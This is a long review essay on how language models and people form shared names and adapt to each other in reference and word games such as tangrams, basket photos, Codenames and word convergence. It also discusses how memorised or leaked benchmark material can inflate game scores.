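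The mixed pairs did much worse, perhaps because people and GPT-5 described the figures differently. When people played together, 68% of descriptions relied on an analogy, such as an ice skater, compared with 5% when GPT-5 played with a copy of itself. The other descriptions mostly listed triangles, angles and positions, with or without an analogy. People in mixed pairs often proposed short names that GPT-5 did not adopt. Most players also stayed closer to their earlier wording after a success than after a failure, but GPT-5 showed no clear sign of this when describing figures to a person.

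In a second experiment, Jones and colleagues told GPT-5 to use analogies, keep its descriptions very short and make them shorter as the game went on. Mixed pairs then used about as few words as pairs of people, and GPT-5's mix of analogies and geometric descriptions looked roughly human. Of the people who played with this version, 59% thought their partner was human, but accuracy improved only a little and stayed well below that of human pairs.

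Jones and colleagues conclude that the ability to form conventions is a property of a pair rather than of an individual. The 99% that GPT-5 reached with a copy of itself is therefore a poor guide to how it will do with other partners, as is also true of self-play in Codenames.

In *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) used photographs of baskets and let the players chat freely. In each of four rounds, the clue-giver described 12 baskets in order and the guesser picked them out of 18. The roles stayed fixed so the researchers could tell which role caused trouble. The model was GPT-5.2 with reasoning set to "none".

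| Clue-giver and guesser | Pairs | Accuracy in round 1 | Average change in accuracy per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person, person | 32 | 80% | +4.0 points |
| GPT-5.2, GPT-5.2 | 18 | 92% | −5.3 points |
| GPT-5.2, person | 17 | 85% | −15.3 points |
| Person, GPT-5.2 | 22 | Below 80% | −1.1 points |

Pairs of people also cut about 75 words per round. The GPT-5.2 pairs used about 1,355 words in the first round, roughly three times as many as people, and about 1,384 in the last. When GPT-5.2 described baskets to a person, the pair started with about twice as many words as pairs of people, and their word count showed no reliable decline.

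One pair of people settled on "scary rodent" for a basket. Another player called a difficult basket "the one we worked hard on last time", which would mean nothing to a newcomer. In a mixed pair, the human clue-giver adopted GPT-5.2's mention of a rabbit basket's feet and finally called it "the front facing rabbit with feet". GPT-5.2 placed the basket correctly but mentioned its red eyes again, a detail the person had just dropped from the description.

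Accuracy with human guessers fell sharply, partly because GPT-5.2 sometimes described the baskets in the wrong order in later rounds. In one game, it described a cat's head when the target was a bucket-shaped basket. No guesser could have identified the target from that description, however good their common ground was. GPT-5.2 had lost its place, which is a serious fault in a partner but a different one from failing to agree on names. The fall in accuracy is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that GPT-5.2 failed to build common ground.

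Zeng and colleagues also paired GPT-5.2 with models from other companies, in at most two games per pairing. With Gemini 3 Pro, accuracy fell to 50% by the fourth round, whichever model guessed. With Claude Opus 4.5 as the guesser, accuracy rose from 25% to 50%, then fell to 8%. These are too few games for precise comparisons, but none of these pairings exceeded 62.5% in the last round, while pairs of GPT-5.2 copies averaged 77%.

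### What the dispute over prompts settled

The two studies seem to contradict each other about pairs of identical models, whose accuracy rose to 99% in one and fell to 77% in the other. Members of both teams then looked for the reason together in *Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Paige and colleagues, 2026). They tested two models with two prompts, and pairs of identical models played ten five-round games with the baskets for each combination of model and prompt, 40 games in all.

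One prompt called for descriptions that were "concise but informative". The other called for descriptions "AS SHORT AS POSSIBLE", with later ones only one or two words long. With the first prompt, GPT-5.2 pairs used 1,251 words per round and GPT-5.5 pairs used 710. With the second, GPT-5.2 pairs used about 465 words (63% fewer) and GPT-5.5 pairs used about 173 (76% fewer). GPT-5.5's descriptions shrank from about five words per basket to fewer than three on average (one was "bunny red eye"), and accuracy was still 97.5%. GPT-5.2's accuracy in the last round was 92.5%. Some of the short names, such as "dark round basket", stayed the same from round to round but were too vague to pick out one basket.

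The paper concludes that prompting explains why the earlier studies disagreed. This seems right about length but not about accuracy. Without a direct instruction to be brief, the GPT-5 pairs in Jones and colleagues' experiment also kept writing nearly 60 words per figure, so the studies had agreed on that point. They disagreed about whether accuracy rises or falls, and in the joint experiment it was high with both prompts.

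A more likely explanation for the fall in accuracy is that GPT-5.2, in the original basket study, had the text of earlier rounds but not the pictures. A person who hears "the one with the thin band" can remember what that basket looked like, but the model had only the words. The joint experiment supplied the old pictures, with correct and incorrect placements marked. It also changed some other details and had no version without the old pictures, so we can't be sure that the pictures made the difference. Still, researchers testing whether a model uses shared history should first make sure that it has access to that history.

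Zeng and colleagues take the joint experiment as a warning about aligning models through instructions. People often state a principle and expect the model to work out what to do. Here the gentler prompt told the models to "be concise but informative", and they did not infer that they could say less as the game went on. The warning is fair, but that prompt also told the clue-giver to describe distinctive features and encourage the guesser to confirm each basket. The models may have been following those instructions at the expense of brevity. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that the prompts differed in several ways and that they can't attribute the result to the order to shorten alone.

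The experiment also had no human players, and partners never changed. A model that uses two words because it was instructed to may do the same with someone who has never seen the baskets.

### Testing for a pact without changing the partner

*Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) addresses more directly whether names are specific to a particular pair. It compares 45 pairs of GPT-5 copies with recordings of 42 pairs of people playing a similar tangram game. Each board had 20 pieces, and the players swapped roles after every correct guess.

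People roughly halved the length of their descriptions the second time a piece came up, from 29.0 words to 15.3. GPT-5's descriptions went from 71.7 words to 69.1. The human pairs found 99.8% of the targets and the GPT-5 pairs 95.0%.

The targets missed in that 95% result were probably all cases of rule-breaking rather than misunderstanding. The GPT-5 pairs missed 45 targets, exactly one per pair, and every one of their games ended when a player broke the rules by revealing a label printed on the pieces. Wang and colleagues report that failures became more common later in the game and link this to players not using shared history. But if a failure ends the game, failures will come late whatever their cause.

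Their main innovation was to build artificial pairs from the transcripts. Suppose Ann and Ben call a piece "the batman", while Carla and Dev call it "the bishop". An artificial pair combines a round where Ann and Ben describe the piece with a round from about the same stage of Carla and Dev's game. All four players know the piece, but the two rounds don't share a history. If words overlap more in real pairs than in artificial ones, the extra overlap probably comes from the real pairs' shared history.

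Among people, about one turn in five in the real games contained wording that the partners shared, and the odds of this were nearly seven times higher than in the artificial pairs. The true difference may be smaller, because words had more chances to recur in the real games, which lasted 78 rounds compared with 10 for the artificial ones. For GPT-5, an average of 97.9% of turns contained shared wording in real pairs and 98.2% in artificial ones.

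This result shows that word overlap proves little by itself. GPT-5's copies used the same words whether or not they had played together, so a researcher who looked only at the real pairs might have mistaken a common habit for an agreement. The result is weaker evidence that GPT-5 formed no pacts. Its turns averaged 59 words, so nearly every turn would share some words with a partner's, and the overlap comparison could miss a pact. GPT-5 pairs also had less opportunity to form one, because each piece came up only 1.7 times per game on average, compared with 3.9 times for people. The lack of shortening is more convincing evidence that they formed none, since people had already cut their descriptions by half at the second mention.

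The artificial pairs also can't replace having people actually switch partners. They show whose words overlap, but no listener has to understand an unfamiliar name, and no clue-giver can notice that a listener is new.

### Training for success and brevity

Models can learn to shorten their descriptions without instructions to do so in the prompt. In *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025) trained Gemma 3 12B, a fairly small open model from Google, on games with another model. The training included no examples of people shortening names over a conversation.

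Each game had four pictures and five rounds. For every target, the clue-giver produced four descriptions, and the guesser made a guess from each. Training then favoured the shortest description that had worked, *u*\*, over every other description *u* for which

|*u*| > |*u*\*| or the guess was wrong

where |*u*| is the number of words. Suppose the target is a photograph of a man with a kite, and another photograph also shows a kite. The descriptions might be "man in a red jacket flying a kite", "red jacket", "man with kite" and "kite", of which only the first two lead to the right guess. Training would then favour "red jacket" over the other three. "Kite" is shorter, but it failed.

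This rule doesn't compare a description with those from earlier rounds. The names can still get shorter, presumably because the guesser also sees the history. "Red jacket" might fail in the first round but succeed in the third, once the guesser has linked a longer description to the photograph.

Vaduguru and colleagues then tested the model with human guessers, in 126 games with photographs and 120 with tangrams across all versions of the model. Over a game with photographs, the trained model's descriptions became 41% shorter and success rose by 16% (15% in the abstract). With tangrams, descriptions became 29% shorter and success rose by 27%. By a picture's fourth repetition, people also responded 52% faster to the photograph model and 35% faster to the tangram model. Familiarity with the pictures could explain some of this speedup but probably not all of it, because people were also faster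 in the last round with the trained model than with the comparison models, after seeing the pictures just as often.

Both parts of the reward, success and brevity, mattered. A version trained only for success was more accurate with people, but its descriptions were much longer and grew by 7% during the game. A leaderboard based only on accuracy would have ranked that version higher, even though people took longer to respond to it. A version trained only for brevity did little better than chance when GPT-5 mini was the guesser.

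The model had practised only with another model, but its short names still worked for humans, so they weren't a private code. The task was easier than the basket game, though, because guessers chose from only four pictures.

Some of the human clue-givers in the study didn't form conventions either. They kept writing long descriptions with new wording each time, and guessers responded to them more slowly. So matching human behavior is a looser standard than the averages suggest, because an AI could meet it by behaving like one of these unhelpful clue-givers.

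### Whether an AI has to ground as people do

A user may not care how an AI arrives at a name. If the two understand each other, it seems not to matter whether the AI reread a transcript or described every triangle. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs' standard, understanding that is good enough for the purpose at hand, doesn't require any particular mechanism.

For a single exchange, this objection is mostly right. In the first round of the basket game, people picked the right basket 85% of the time from GPT-5.2's descriptions and 80% of the time from other people's. A newcomer can also use a long description, but wouldn't understand a phrase like "the one we worked hard on last time".

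In longer exchanges, the AI often didn't understand people. After five rounds, pairs of a person and GPT-5 in Jones and colleagues' first experiment still failed on about three figures in ten. People shorten their descriptions whether or not the AI does, so an AI that can't follow a private short name will misunderstand people more as they get to know the task, even if its own descriptions are long and careful.

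Partners also use grounding to discover that something has gone wrong. In one basket game, GPT-5.2 described a basket that the guesser had placed earlier, and the person replied, "that was already placed". GPT-5.2 answered "Got it" and wrongly told the person that the basket was correct for the current position. A human partner would probably have realised that they had lost their place. In the overall accuracy score, this is one more wrong basket, indistinguishable from a mix-up between two similar ones. Someone also has to make the effort to repair such mistakes. People who worked with GPT-5.2 rated its capability at 2.6 to 2.8 out of 5 on average, while those who worked with another person rated their partner at 4.7 to 4.8.

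An AI could avoid all these problems in its own way and still count as collaboratively aligned, but it would have to handle a change of partner. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark's design would need few changes to test this. After five rounds, a new person would take over while the model kept its record of the earlier game, and researchers would tell it whether the newcomer had seen that game. A model that keeps track of its partner should use "red jacket" with someone who watched and a fuller description with someone who didn't. If it uses "red jacket" with both, it has learned to be brief but not to adapt to its listener. The newcomer's accuracy in their first round would show how much that matters, and it might not matter much if anyone would understand the name.

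## How people adapt to an AI in a word-convergence game

People also adapt to AI partners. In the basket experiment, one person began mentioning a rabbit's feet because GPT-5.2 had done so, but a pair's score doesn't show which partner adapted. In *Human Alignment*, Cazalets, Janssens and colleagues (2025) studied how people adapt using the Word Synchronization Challenge, in which two players each reveal a word at the same time and repeat this until their words match. Improvisers know the game as Convergence or Mind Meld.

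In this study, a game could last up to 16 rounds. Neither player could reuse a word that had already come up, so nobody could win by repeating the partner's last word.

### From "sunshine" and "cellar" to "door"

One of the study's games, between a person and OpenAI's GPT-4o, went like this:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | sunshine | stairs | step | dark | loft | hatch | door |
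| GPT-4o | cellar | rays | basement | ladder | shadow | attic | door |

In round 2, the players seem to have swapped places. The person went from GPT-4o's "cellar" to "stairs", while GPT-4o went from the person's "sunshine" to "rays". They did much the same in rounds 4 and 5, like two people in a corridor who keep stepping aside in the same direction. In round 6, the person's "hatch" stayed close to their own "loft", and GPT-4o's "attic" was also close to "loft". Now that both were in the same part of the house, they met at "door". (Some of the moves are ambiguous. "Basement" could come from the person's "stairs" or from GPT-4o's own "cellar".)

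A player can move towards the partner's last word, stay near their own, or aim for something in between. The players don't meet if both stay, or if both move all the way and swap places. Staying put is therefore sometimes the most helpful choice, provided the partner is moving.

### Two more rounds with GPT-4o

Cazalets and colleagues recruited 20 native English speakers in the United Kingdom. Each was to play eight games with another person and eight with GPT-4o. In half of the games with each type of partner, the screen correctly labelled the partner as a human or an AI. In the other half, it showed the opposite label. This design separates the effect of playing with an AI from the effect of believing that the partner is an AI.

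| Real partner | Partner according to the screen | Games kept | Games won | Average rounds when won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 50 | 76% | 6.8 |
| Person | AI | 39 | 79% | 6.0 |
| GPT-4o | Person | 67 | 67% | 8.3 |
| GPT-4o | AI | 72 | 75% | 8.5 |

Overall, successful games took 6.4 rounds with people and 8.4 with GPT-4o, a statistically significant difference. The label on the screen made no significant difference. Pairs of people won 78% of their 89 games and mixed pairs won 72% of their 139. This difference is not significant, but with this many games, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 17 points in favour of human partners to 5 points in favour of GPT-4o.

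That range is probably still too narrow, because it treats the games as independent even though the same 20 people played them. Twenty people who play eight games each among themselves can complete only 80, so either some of the 89 human games were counted twice, once for each player, or some people played extra games.

### Why people's words stayed further away

To see how players chose their words, Cazalets and colleagues used ConceptNet, a public database of links between everyday concepts, to score how strongly each word was linked to the player's own previous word and to the partner's. People's words were less closely linked to GPT-4o's last word than to a human partner's, again regardless of what the screen said about the partner.

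Cazalets and colleagues suggest that people noticed GPT-4o moving towards their words more than a person would, so they stayed near their own previous words and let GPT-4o converge on them. Two of their other results don't fit this explanation well. People's words were not significantly closer to their own previous words when they played with GPT-4o. And when players described their partner's strategy after each game, what they said about GPT-4o and about people did not differ significantly. Players may have reacted without being aware of it, but the study provides no direct evidence that they noticed GPT-4o's behaviour.

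If people had stood still while GPT-4o came to them, the games should also have been fairly quick. They took two rounds longer.

A difference in vocabulary could also explain these results. If GPT-4o chose words that people connect with fewer things, people would find it harder to think of a word close to GPT-4o's, but no harder to stay close to their own. Cazalets and colleagues acknowledge that this may account for part of the delay, although they think their analysis also shows some real adaptation. Word-association data make a vocabulary difference plausible. Rodriguez and colleagues found that people's answers were typically about as common in English as the word they were responding to, while Qwen's were nearly five times as common. That comparison didn't include GPT-4o, which may differ from people in some other way.

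The prompt may also matter. Each round, GPT-4o received both players' last words and a question about which word "would be most likely for next round". The published prompts imply, but never state, that the players should end up on the same word. People might have behaved quite differently if the prompt had told GPT-4o to stay near its own word. GPT-4o is also far behind the best models of late 2026.

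An earlier workshop version of *Human Alignment* reported that people's beliefs about their partner changed the effect. The published version found no significant sign of this. Such a change would be hard to detect with 20 players unless it was large, so the question is still open.

We can be fairly confident that these people took longer to converge with this version of GPT-4o than with each other. It is less clear whether they changed their strategy or just had a harder partner. To find out, researchers could show new players pairs of words from these games, without saying who wrote which, and ask for the next word. If the new players still stayed further from GPT-4o's words than from other people's, the words themselves would be at least part of the reason.

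### Splitting a pair's score

If an AI ignores its partner and just lists parts of a house ("cellar", "stairs", "attic"), an attentive person will soon notice the pattern and say "roof" at the same time as the AI. The pair gets a good score, and anyone who sees only the score might conclude that the AI understands people, although only the person adapted.

Having many players each play with many partners helps to separate the player's contribution to the result from the partner's. In this invented example, three people each play with three AIs. The numbers are how many rounds each pair took to reach the same word, so lower is better.

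| | AI A | AI B | AI C | Person's mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maya | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Tom | 7 | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| Priya | 8 | 10 | 12 | 10 |
| AI's mean | 7 | 8 | 9 | 8 |

Each score is the sum of four parts:

score = overall mean + person's share + AI's share + match

A player's share is that player's mean minus the overall mean of 8 rounds. Priya's share is 10 − 8 = +2, and A's is 7 − 8 = −1. We would therefore expect Priya and A to need 8 + 2 − 1 = 9 rounds together. They needed 8, so their match is −1, meaning they took one round fewer than expected.

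Tom and B also needed 8 rounds, but their shares and match are all zero. If researchers had tested A only with Priya and B only with Tom, the two AIs would have looked equally good, but across all three people, A is a round faster than B.

Psychologists call this approach the social relations model. They use it to ask, for example, whether one person trusts another because the first is trusting, because the second is trustworthy, or because of something particular to the two of them. Locke (2016) explains in *Social Relations Model* that a single measurement of each pair can't separate how well two players suit each other from luck. Priya and A may just have had a good game, so each pair has to play several times.

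Having few partners also makes players look more different than they are, because a lucky match or two can shift a player's mean. Kenny's *Mathematics of the SRM* gives an example with six people, whose estimated shares have a variance of 1.77. Correcting for the limited number of partners reduces it to 1.31. When Kenny analyses the same data in groups of four, the uncorrected variance rises to 2.11. A leaderboard that tests every AI with the same two or three people would have this problem too.

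The same calculation for the word-vector agents in Codenames shows that nearly all the difference among their four scores comes from the pairing. GloVe and Word2Vec averaged 6.0 turns with copies of themselves and 12.3 with each other. Whether the agents matched therefore moved each score about three turns from the overall average, while the choice of clue-giver or guesser moved it by less than half a turn.

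In human teams, at least, a person's share of the team's result can reflect a real difference between individuals. Weidmann and Deming (2021), in *Team Players*, randomly assigned people to several teams and predicted each team's performance from its members' skills. Some people consistently made their teams do better than predicted. These "team players" scored higher than others on a test of social intelligence but did not differ in IQ or personality.

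People who play with an AI may also notice how much it contributes. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025) compared possible predictors of people's ratings of an AI's teamwork in a cooperative card game. The AI's average score with other AIs predicted the ratings better than its score with people did. Perhaps people give less credit for a good result when they had to make up for their partner's mistakes, though the correlation alone can't show this.

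A player's share measures how much they help, not how much they adapt. Maya needed six rounds with every AI, perhaps because she adjusts to each one, or because her words are so predictable that every AI can match them.

### Partners who follow fixed rules

Researchers can measure adaptation by keeping one player's strategy fixed. Yang, Gudavalli and Hu (2026) did this in *Rational Use of Time for Social Coordination in Humans and AI*, using the card game The Mind. Two players hold cards numbered from 1 to 100 and must play all of them in ascending order without communicating. The only clue to a partner's hand is how long the partner waits. Yang and colleagues deliberately didn't pair people with each other, because it's hard to tell who is adapting to whom when two players with unknown strategies are both changing.

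150 people each played ten levels with one of five rule-based partners. Apart from one that played at random, the simplest partner waited half a second for every number between the last card played and its own lowest card. If the last card was 10 and its lowest was 30, it waited ten seconds. One version kept this tempo for the whole game. Another adjusted its tempo after every card, giving 30% weight to the latest play. If a person played a card 20 numbers higher after six seconds, or 0.3 seconds per number, the partner's tempo would change from 0.5 to 0.44 seconds per number (0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.3).

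When a pair improves even though one partner never changes, the improvement must come from the other player or from luck. That player may only have become better at the game in general, so researchers also need to check whether people play differently with different partners.

Yang and colleagues tested language models, including GPT-6 Astra, one of the strongest models of 2026, with the same partners. The best models succeeded about as often as people, or more often, but none of them adapted efficiently to their partner over the game the way people did. A model can therefore get a good joint score without adapting much to its partner.

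A word-convergence game could test whether people adapt by pairing them with two different programs. One might always choose the unused word closest to its own last word, so the pair can converge only if the person moves toward the program's words. The other might always choose the unused word closest to the person's last word, so a helpful person should learn to stay near their own last word. People who behave the same way with both programs aren't adapting.

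### Who moves in ordinary chats

Logs of real conversations are messier than games, but researchers can still measure each direction separately. Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, used this measure:

convergence of B to A = *P*(B uses a word | A has just used it) − *P*(B uses the word)

Suppose ChatGPT uses the word "method" in 5% of all its replies, but in 50% of its replies to messages that contain the word. Its convergence on "method" is then 0.45.

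Blevins applied the measure to 100 common nouns in 5,000 English conversations with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, the models behind earlier versions of ChatGPT. ChatGPT's average was 0.442 and its users' was 0.141. In two collections of conversations between people, the averages ranged from 0.103 to 0.132. ChatGPT thus took up its users' words far more than they took up its words, while users took up ChatGPT's words about as much as people take up each other's. Part of the difference is probably due to ChatGPT's role of answering questions, since it's hard to answer a question about a file without saying "file".

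In *Who Accommodates Whom?*, Chen, Guan and Jeong (2026) point out that a user's message may resemble the AI's previous reply because the user moved towards the AI, or because the AI had already moved towards the user. They therefore measured both directions in 1,319 conversations with GPT-4o, comparing the use of small words such as pronouns and articles, with replies from unrelated conversations as a baseline. GPT-4o's similarity to its user exceeded the baseline by 1.8 times as much as the user's similarity to GPT-4o did. GPT-4o's similarity was highest in its first reply, then dropped and stayed level. Users became slightly more similar to GPT-4o on average as the conversation went on, but their similarity rose in only 50.2% of conversations.

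Story writing gives a result more like the word game's. In the sessions analysed in *Directional Alignment and Narrative Agency in Human-LLM Co-Writing* (2026), people's contributions were closer in meaning to their own previous turn than to the AI's. That could be a reaction to the AI, but a writer with a plot in mind might do the same with a human co-author.

Together, these studies make it plausible that the AI does much of the adapting in ordinary chats, as Cazalets and colleagues suspected it did in their game. They don't show that people respond by not adapting.

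### Mixed groups in a collective word search

Adaptation can also pass through a chain of players who never meet. In *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search*, Li, Marjieh and colleagues (2026) had players look for a hidden word such as "harbor" or "compass". After each guess, they saw a score based on how close the guess was to the target in Word2Vec. A game had ten rounds of ten guesses, and each round began with the best guess so far and its score. The study compared four conditions:

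| Condition | Who played the ten rounds | People |
|---|---|---|
| People in a chain | A different person each round | 210 |
| People alone | One person played every round | 179 |
| AI only | Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model | None |
| Mixed chain | A person or Gemini, chosen at random each round | 114 |

The people in mixed chains didn't know that some of the guesses came from an AI. Averaged over all rounds, the best guess scored 87.76 in mixed chains and 65.25 with AI only, on a scale where the target itself would score about 202. Mixed chains also did significantly better than people working alone or in human-only chains, but the human-only chains caught up by the ninth and tenth rounds, so the advantage over them was mainly speed.

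Gemini got stuck when it played by itself. In 99% of rounds, it mainly looked for words near the hint, even when the hint had a poor score. People were more willing to try something unrelated after such a hint. Differences between AI models also helped a little. Chains that mixed Gemini with GPT-5.1 averaged 72.83, an improvement about a third as large as the one from mixing Gemini with people.

Li and colleagues conclude that people and AI adapted to each other. Gemini did much better in mixed chains than in AI-only ones, and its guesses were more varied. People's guesses were also more varied in mixed chains than in human-only ones, but their scores were no better.

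These results could have occurred without Gemini changing its behaviour. If a person finds "boat" when the target is "harbor", Gemini can do better by searching near "boat", just as it would have searched near a worse hint. The mixed chains' strategies looked more flexible than Gemini's own, but people played about half of those rounds. To test for adaptation, researchers could give Gemini hints with equal scores, some found by people and some by Gemini, and compare what it does next. If it searches the same way from both, people improved the results by giving it better starting points.

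## Winning by memory, by leaked material or by chance

In a mixed pair, one player's skill can hide the other's weakness. A team can even win at Codenames without any language skill. The bot in Dan Luu's *How good can you be at Codenames without knowing any words?* does this by looking only at where the words are on the board.

### A bot that knows no words

Luu's team once had to find all its remaining words in a single turn, and the clue wasn't enough to identify them. A teammate pointed out that most of the words they were considering would make a pattern that looked "too weird". The team picked its last word by position and won.

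Luu's bot worked because the box contains only 40 key cards, which show clue-givers which squares belong to which team. Each card can face four ways, and the bot stores all 160 resulting layouts. It does nothing until its opponents have revealed enough words to rule out every layout but one, and then it picks all of its own words at once.

A rough calculation shows how soon that happens. Suppose the opponents have nine words and the layouts are random arrangements. When the opponents reveal one of their words, a wrong layout still fits only if it also gives them that square. The chance of this is 9/25 for the first word, 8/24 for the second, and so on. After *k* words, the average number of wrong layouts that still fit is

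159 × 9/25 × 8/24 × … × (10 − *k*)/(26 − *k*)

| Words revealed | Wrong layouts that still fit, on average | Chance that only the right layout is left |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.8 | Under 1% |
| 4 | 1.6 | 20% |
| 5 | 0.4 | 69% |
| 6 | 0.1 | 93% |

Luu gave human opponents a big advantage. They could click on any squares they liked, as if their clues always worked, and by default they had three guesses per turn. They still needed three turns to finish, and the bot would usually know the layout after two. This fits Luu's report that the bot won most of its games against every player who tried it, unless the player turned on a display of the layouts that were still possible.

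The table is only approximate, because the printed layouts may be less varied than random ones. The bot also breaks the rule that guessers must make at least one guess per turn. A legal version would sometimes hit a wrong word early, but each guess would also reveal more about the layout.

The trick fails if a computer shuffles the key for every game. There are 25!/(9! × 8! × 7! × 1!) possible layouts, or about 210 billion. After six reveals, the bot's eight words could be any eight of the remaining 19, with all 75,582 combinations equally likely.

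Some AI tests are therefore safe. Stephenson and colleagues label their example board with a random seed, a number that a program uses to generate random choices, so they probably don't use the printed layouts. In Cserháti's online game *Codenames*, people guess from an AI's clues, with a new board of 20 words each round. They don't see which guesses were right until they have finished guessing.

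The trick also works in tests that use the printed cards or digital copies of them. Tests that reuse a fixed set of boards have a worse problem. If someone posted a benchmark's 130 boards online with their keys, a model trained on that page could match a board by its 25 words and identify every target before the first clue.

### What a model may have seen

That would be a clear case of contamination. Most material in word-game research is public, but some of it would help a model much more than the rest.

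| Material | What a model could learn from it |
|---|---|
| Codenames word lists | Which words may appear, but not which are targets |
| The BIG-bench Codenames task | Hints together with the words they refer to |
| The published list of Wavelength cards | The scales, but not the targets or clues |
| Standard tangrams and photograph sets | Names and captions that people have already given the pictures |
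| Word-association norms | Which answers people give most often |

The BIG-bench task is the most worrying for Codenames because it includes answers. GPT-4 could have reused the original hints when it gave clues for 50 items built from that data.

Association norms are the largest source of human answers. *The "LLM World of Words" English free association norms* (2024) used a downloadable file from the Small World of Words project, which has 100 sets of human responses for each of 12,282 words. It also collected and published language models' associations for the same words. Later models may therefore learn from associations generated by other models.

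Bean and colleagues point out that partial answers and closely related material can undermine a result, as leaked answers can. Developers also tend to keep the methods that raise scores on a popular benchmark, so their models can come to suit that benchmark even if nobody has trained them on its answers.

### Looking for traces of memory

Nobody seems to have published a test of whether models have memorised Codenames boards or association norms, so the nearest evidence comes from questionnaires about personality and values. In *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, Han, Song and colleagues (2025) tested 21 models on four well-known ones. They removed the key word from each statement, such as "reserved" in "I see myself as someone who is reserved", and asked the model to supply it. The average success rate was 39%, and GPT-5's was 79%.

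A good guesser could fill some of those gaps without having seen the questionnaire, and Han and colleagues had no model known to be unexposed for comparison. In a more convincing test, they gave models only a questionnaire's name and a statement's number, and asked for the statement. The average model's answers were no closer to the original than a generic definition of the trait (0.31 against 0.32 on a measure of similarity). GPT-5 scored 0.56, which is hard to explain without memorization.

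Tests on word norms found less sign of leakage. Trott (2024), in *Can large language models help augment English psycholinguistic datasets?*, had GPT-4 rate how much words sound like what they mean, as "slurp" does. Its ratings correlated .63 with human ratings released after its training, but only .53 and .58 with two older sets that covered some of the same words. If GPT-4 had been reproducing published ratings, its ratings should have matched the older sets better. Newer models may well have been trained on all three sets.

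Leaked norms could also help with words that aren't in them. In *To Words and Beyond* (2026), models' estimates of how memorable words are didn't correlate with human results, but training on a few hundred human results generally fixed this. *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (Conde, Grandury and colleagues, 2025) similarly reports that training on 2,000 ratings of Spanish words improved a model's estimates for other words. A test with new words wouldn't detect this kind of exposure. It isn't clear that the test should, because by then the model has learned something true about people.

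Even when a model remembers test material, memory may not explain its score. *lmgame-Bench* (2025) asked models to put shuffled images from the first level of Super Mario Bros. in the right order. A few did moderately well, but scores on this task didn't significantly predict which models played the game best. Researchers could run a similar test with Codenames by giving models half the words from a published board, asking for the rest, and checking whether the models that remember more also win more.

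### Whether a partner makes memory useless

Games seem better protected than exams against memorisation. *Clembench* (2023), a collection of conversation games for testing language models, argues that researchers can generate new rounds even if the game itself was in the training data. A human partner adds protection, because a memorised clue fails if the partner doesn't understand it.

Pairs of words do repeat across games, though, even if whole boards hardly ever do. The 400 Codenames words make more than 10³⁹ possible boards but only 79,800 pairs, and every board with nine targets contains 36 pairs of targets. A player who already has a good clue for most pairs only has to check that the clue doesn't also fit other words on the board.

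People do this on a smaller scale. In Just One, another cooperative game, players write clues for a single word at a time. After perhaps 20 to 40 plays, Luu's group had a good clue ready for almost every word. Luu thinks Codenames stays challenging for longer because there are so many combinations to learn. That is true for people, but a language model could plausibly learn tens of thousands of stock clues.

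Published norms help with partners too, because they show which associations are common enough to work with many strangers.

Whether relying on stock clues counts as cheating depends on the claim being tested. It doesn't if the claim is about shared-meaning alignment, because that includes knowing common associations, wherever the AI learned them. If the claim is that the AI works out what a particular partner will understand, stock clues could explain its success instead. One way to check is to choose partners for whom the stock clue is bad. "Car" may be a fine clue for BOOT with a British partner, but an AI that still uses it after learning that its partner is American isn't adapting to the partner. Winning with a memorised key is no evidence for either claim.

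### What the remedies leave uncovered

The most direct remedy is to make new items. Beyer, Chalamalasetti and colleagues (2024), in *clembench-2024*, did this for every game in the Clembench collection and compared the new ranking of 19 models with the old one. The rank correlation was .71, so the same model came out ahead both times in roughly 85% of pairs. They take this as a sign that the benchmark measures skill at the games rather than knowledge of particular items.

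The ranking is weak evidence of that, because a leak that helped every model equally wouldn't change it. The scores did change. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, for example, fell from 60.9 to 51.1. But Beyer and colleagues also corrected some scoring rules between the two runs, so we can't tell how much of the drop came from the new items. In Codenames, stock clues would work just as well on new boards made from the old 400 words.

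New items need new human answers. Conde and colleagues recommend that researchers collect their own ratings, but warn that participants may use AI to answer, in which case the study would partly compare the AI with itself. They suggest checking that no participant's answers match a popular chatbot's better than they match other people's.

Another option is to test a model on items published after its training ended. In *Language Models are Crossword Solvers* (2024), GPT-4 Turbo solved 18.5% of such cryptic clues from *The Guardian* and 18.7% of older ones, so memory probably hadn't helped much. *Missed Connections* (2024) tested the same model on the *New York Times* game Connections, in which players sort 16 words into four groups. This was an even cleaner test because the game first appeared in July 2023, three months after the model's training data ended. The model had surely seen the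 words and most of the categories before, though, even if the puzzles were new.

Testing models on items newer than their training data also has practical problems. Outsiders can't verify when a company stopped adding training data, and an item that is new for one model is old for the next. Recent items are also scarce. *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025) used 31 new Connections puzzles and 19 word puzzles that its researchers wrote. With 19 puzzles, a score of about 50% has a margin of error of about 22 percentage points.

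Small samples also make it easy to miss a leak. *ReasoningWeekly* (2025) found no significant difference between models' results on radio word puzzles from before and after December 2024 (*p* = 0.129). But the published statistics imply that this test compared only nine pairs of scores, so it could easily have missed a modest effect.

Researchers can also alter existing items. *Dynamic Benchmarking of Reasoning Capabilities in Code Large Language Models* (2025) deliberately trained small models on parts of a programming test. The more of the test they had seen, the better they did on it, while their scores on other tests hardly changed. Most of the advantage disappeared when the test was randomly regenerated for each run. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reworded exam questions and found that accuracy fell. Searching the web for the original questions missed much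 of the memorisation that the models' behaviour suggested, so failing to find a question online is weak evidence that a model hasn't memorised it.

In Codenames, the easiest alteration is to keep the words and change the key. On the six-word board, "lake" was a clue for RIVER and SWAN. If BANK becomes a target and SWAN a decoy, "lake" is a bad clue, and a model that still gives it is probably relying on a stock answer. But a changed board may also be harder, so researchers should have people play both versions and check whether the AI's score drops more than theirs.

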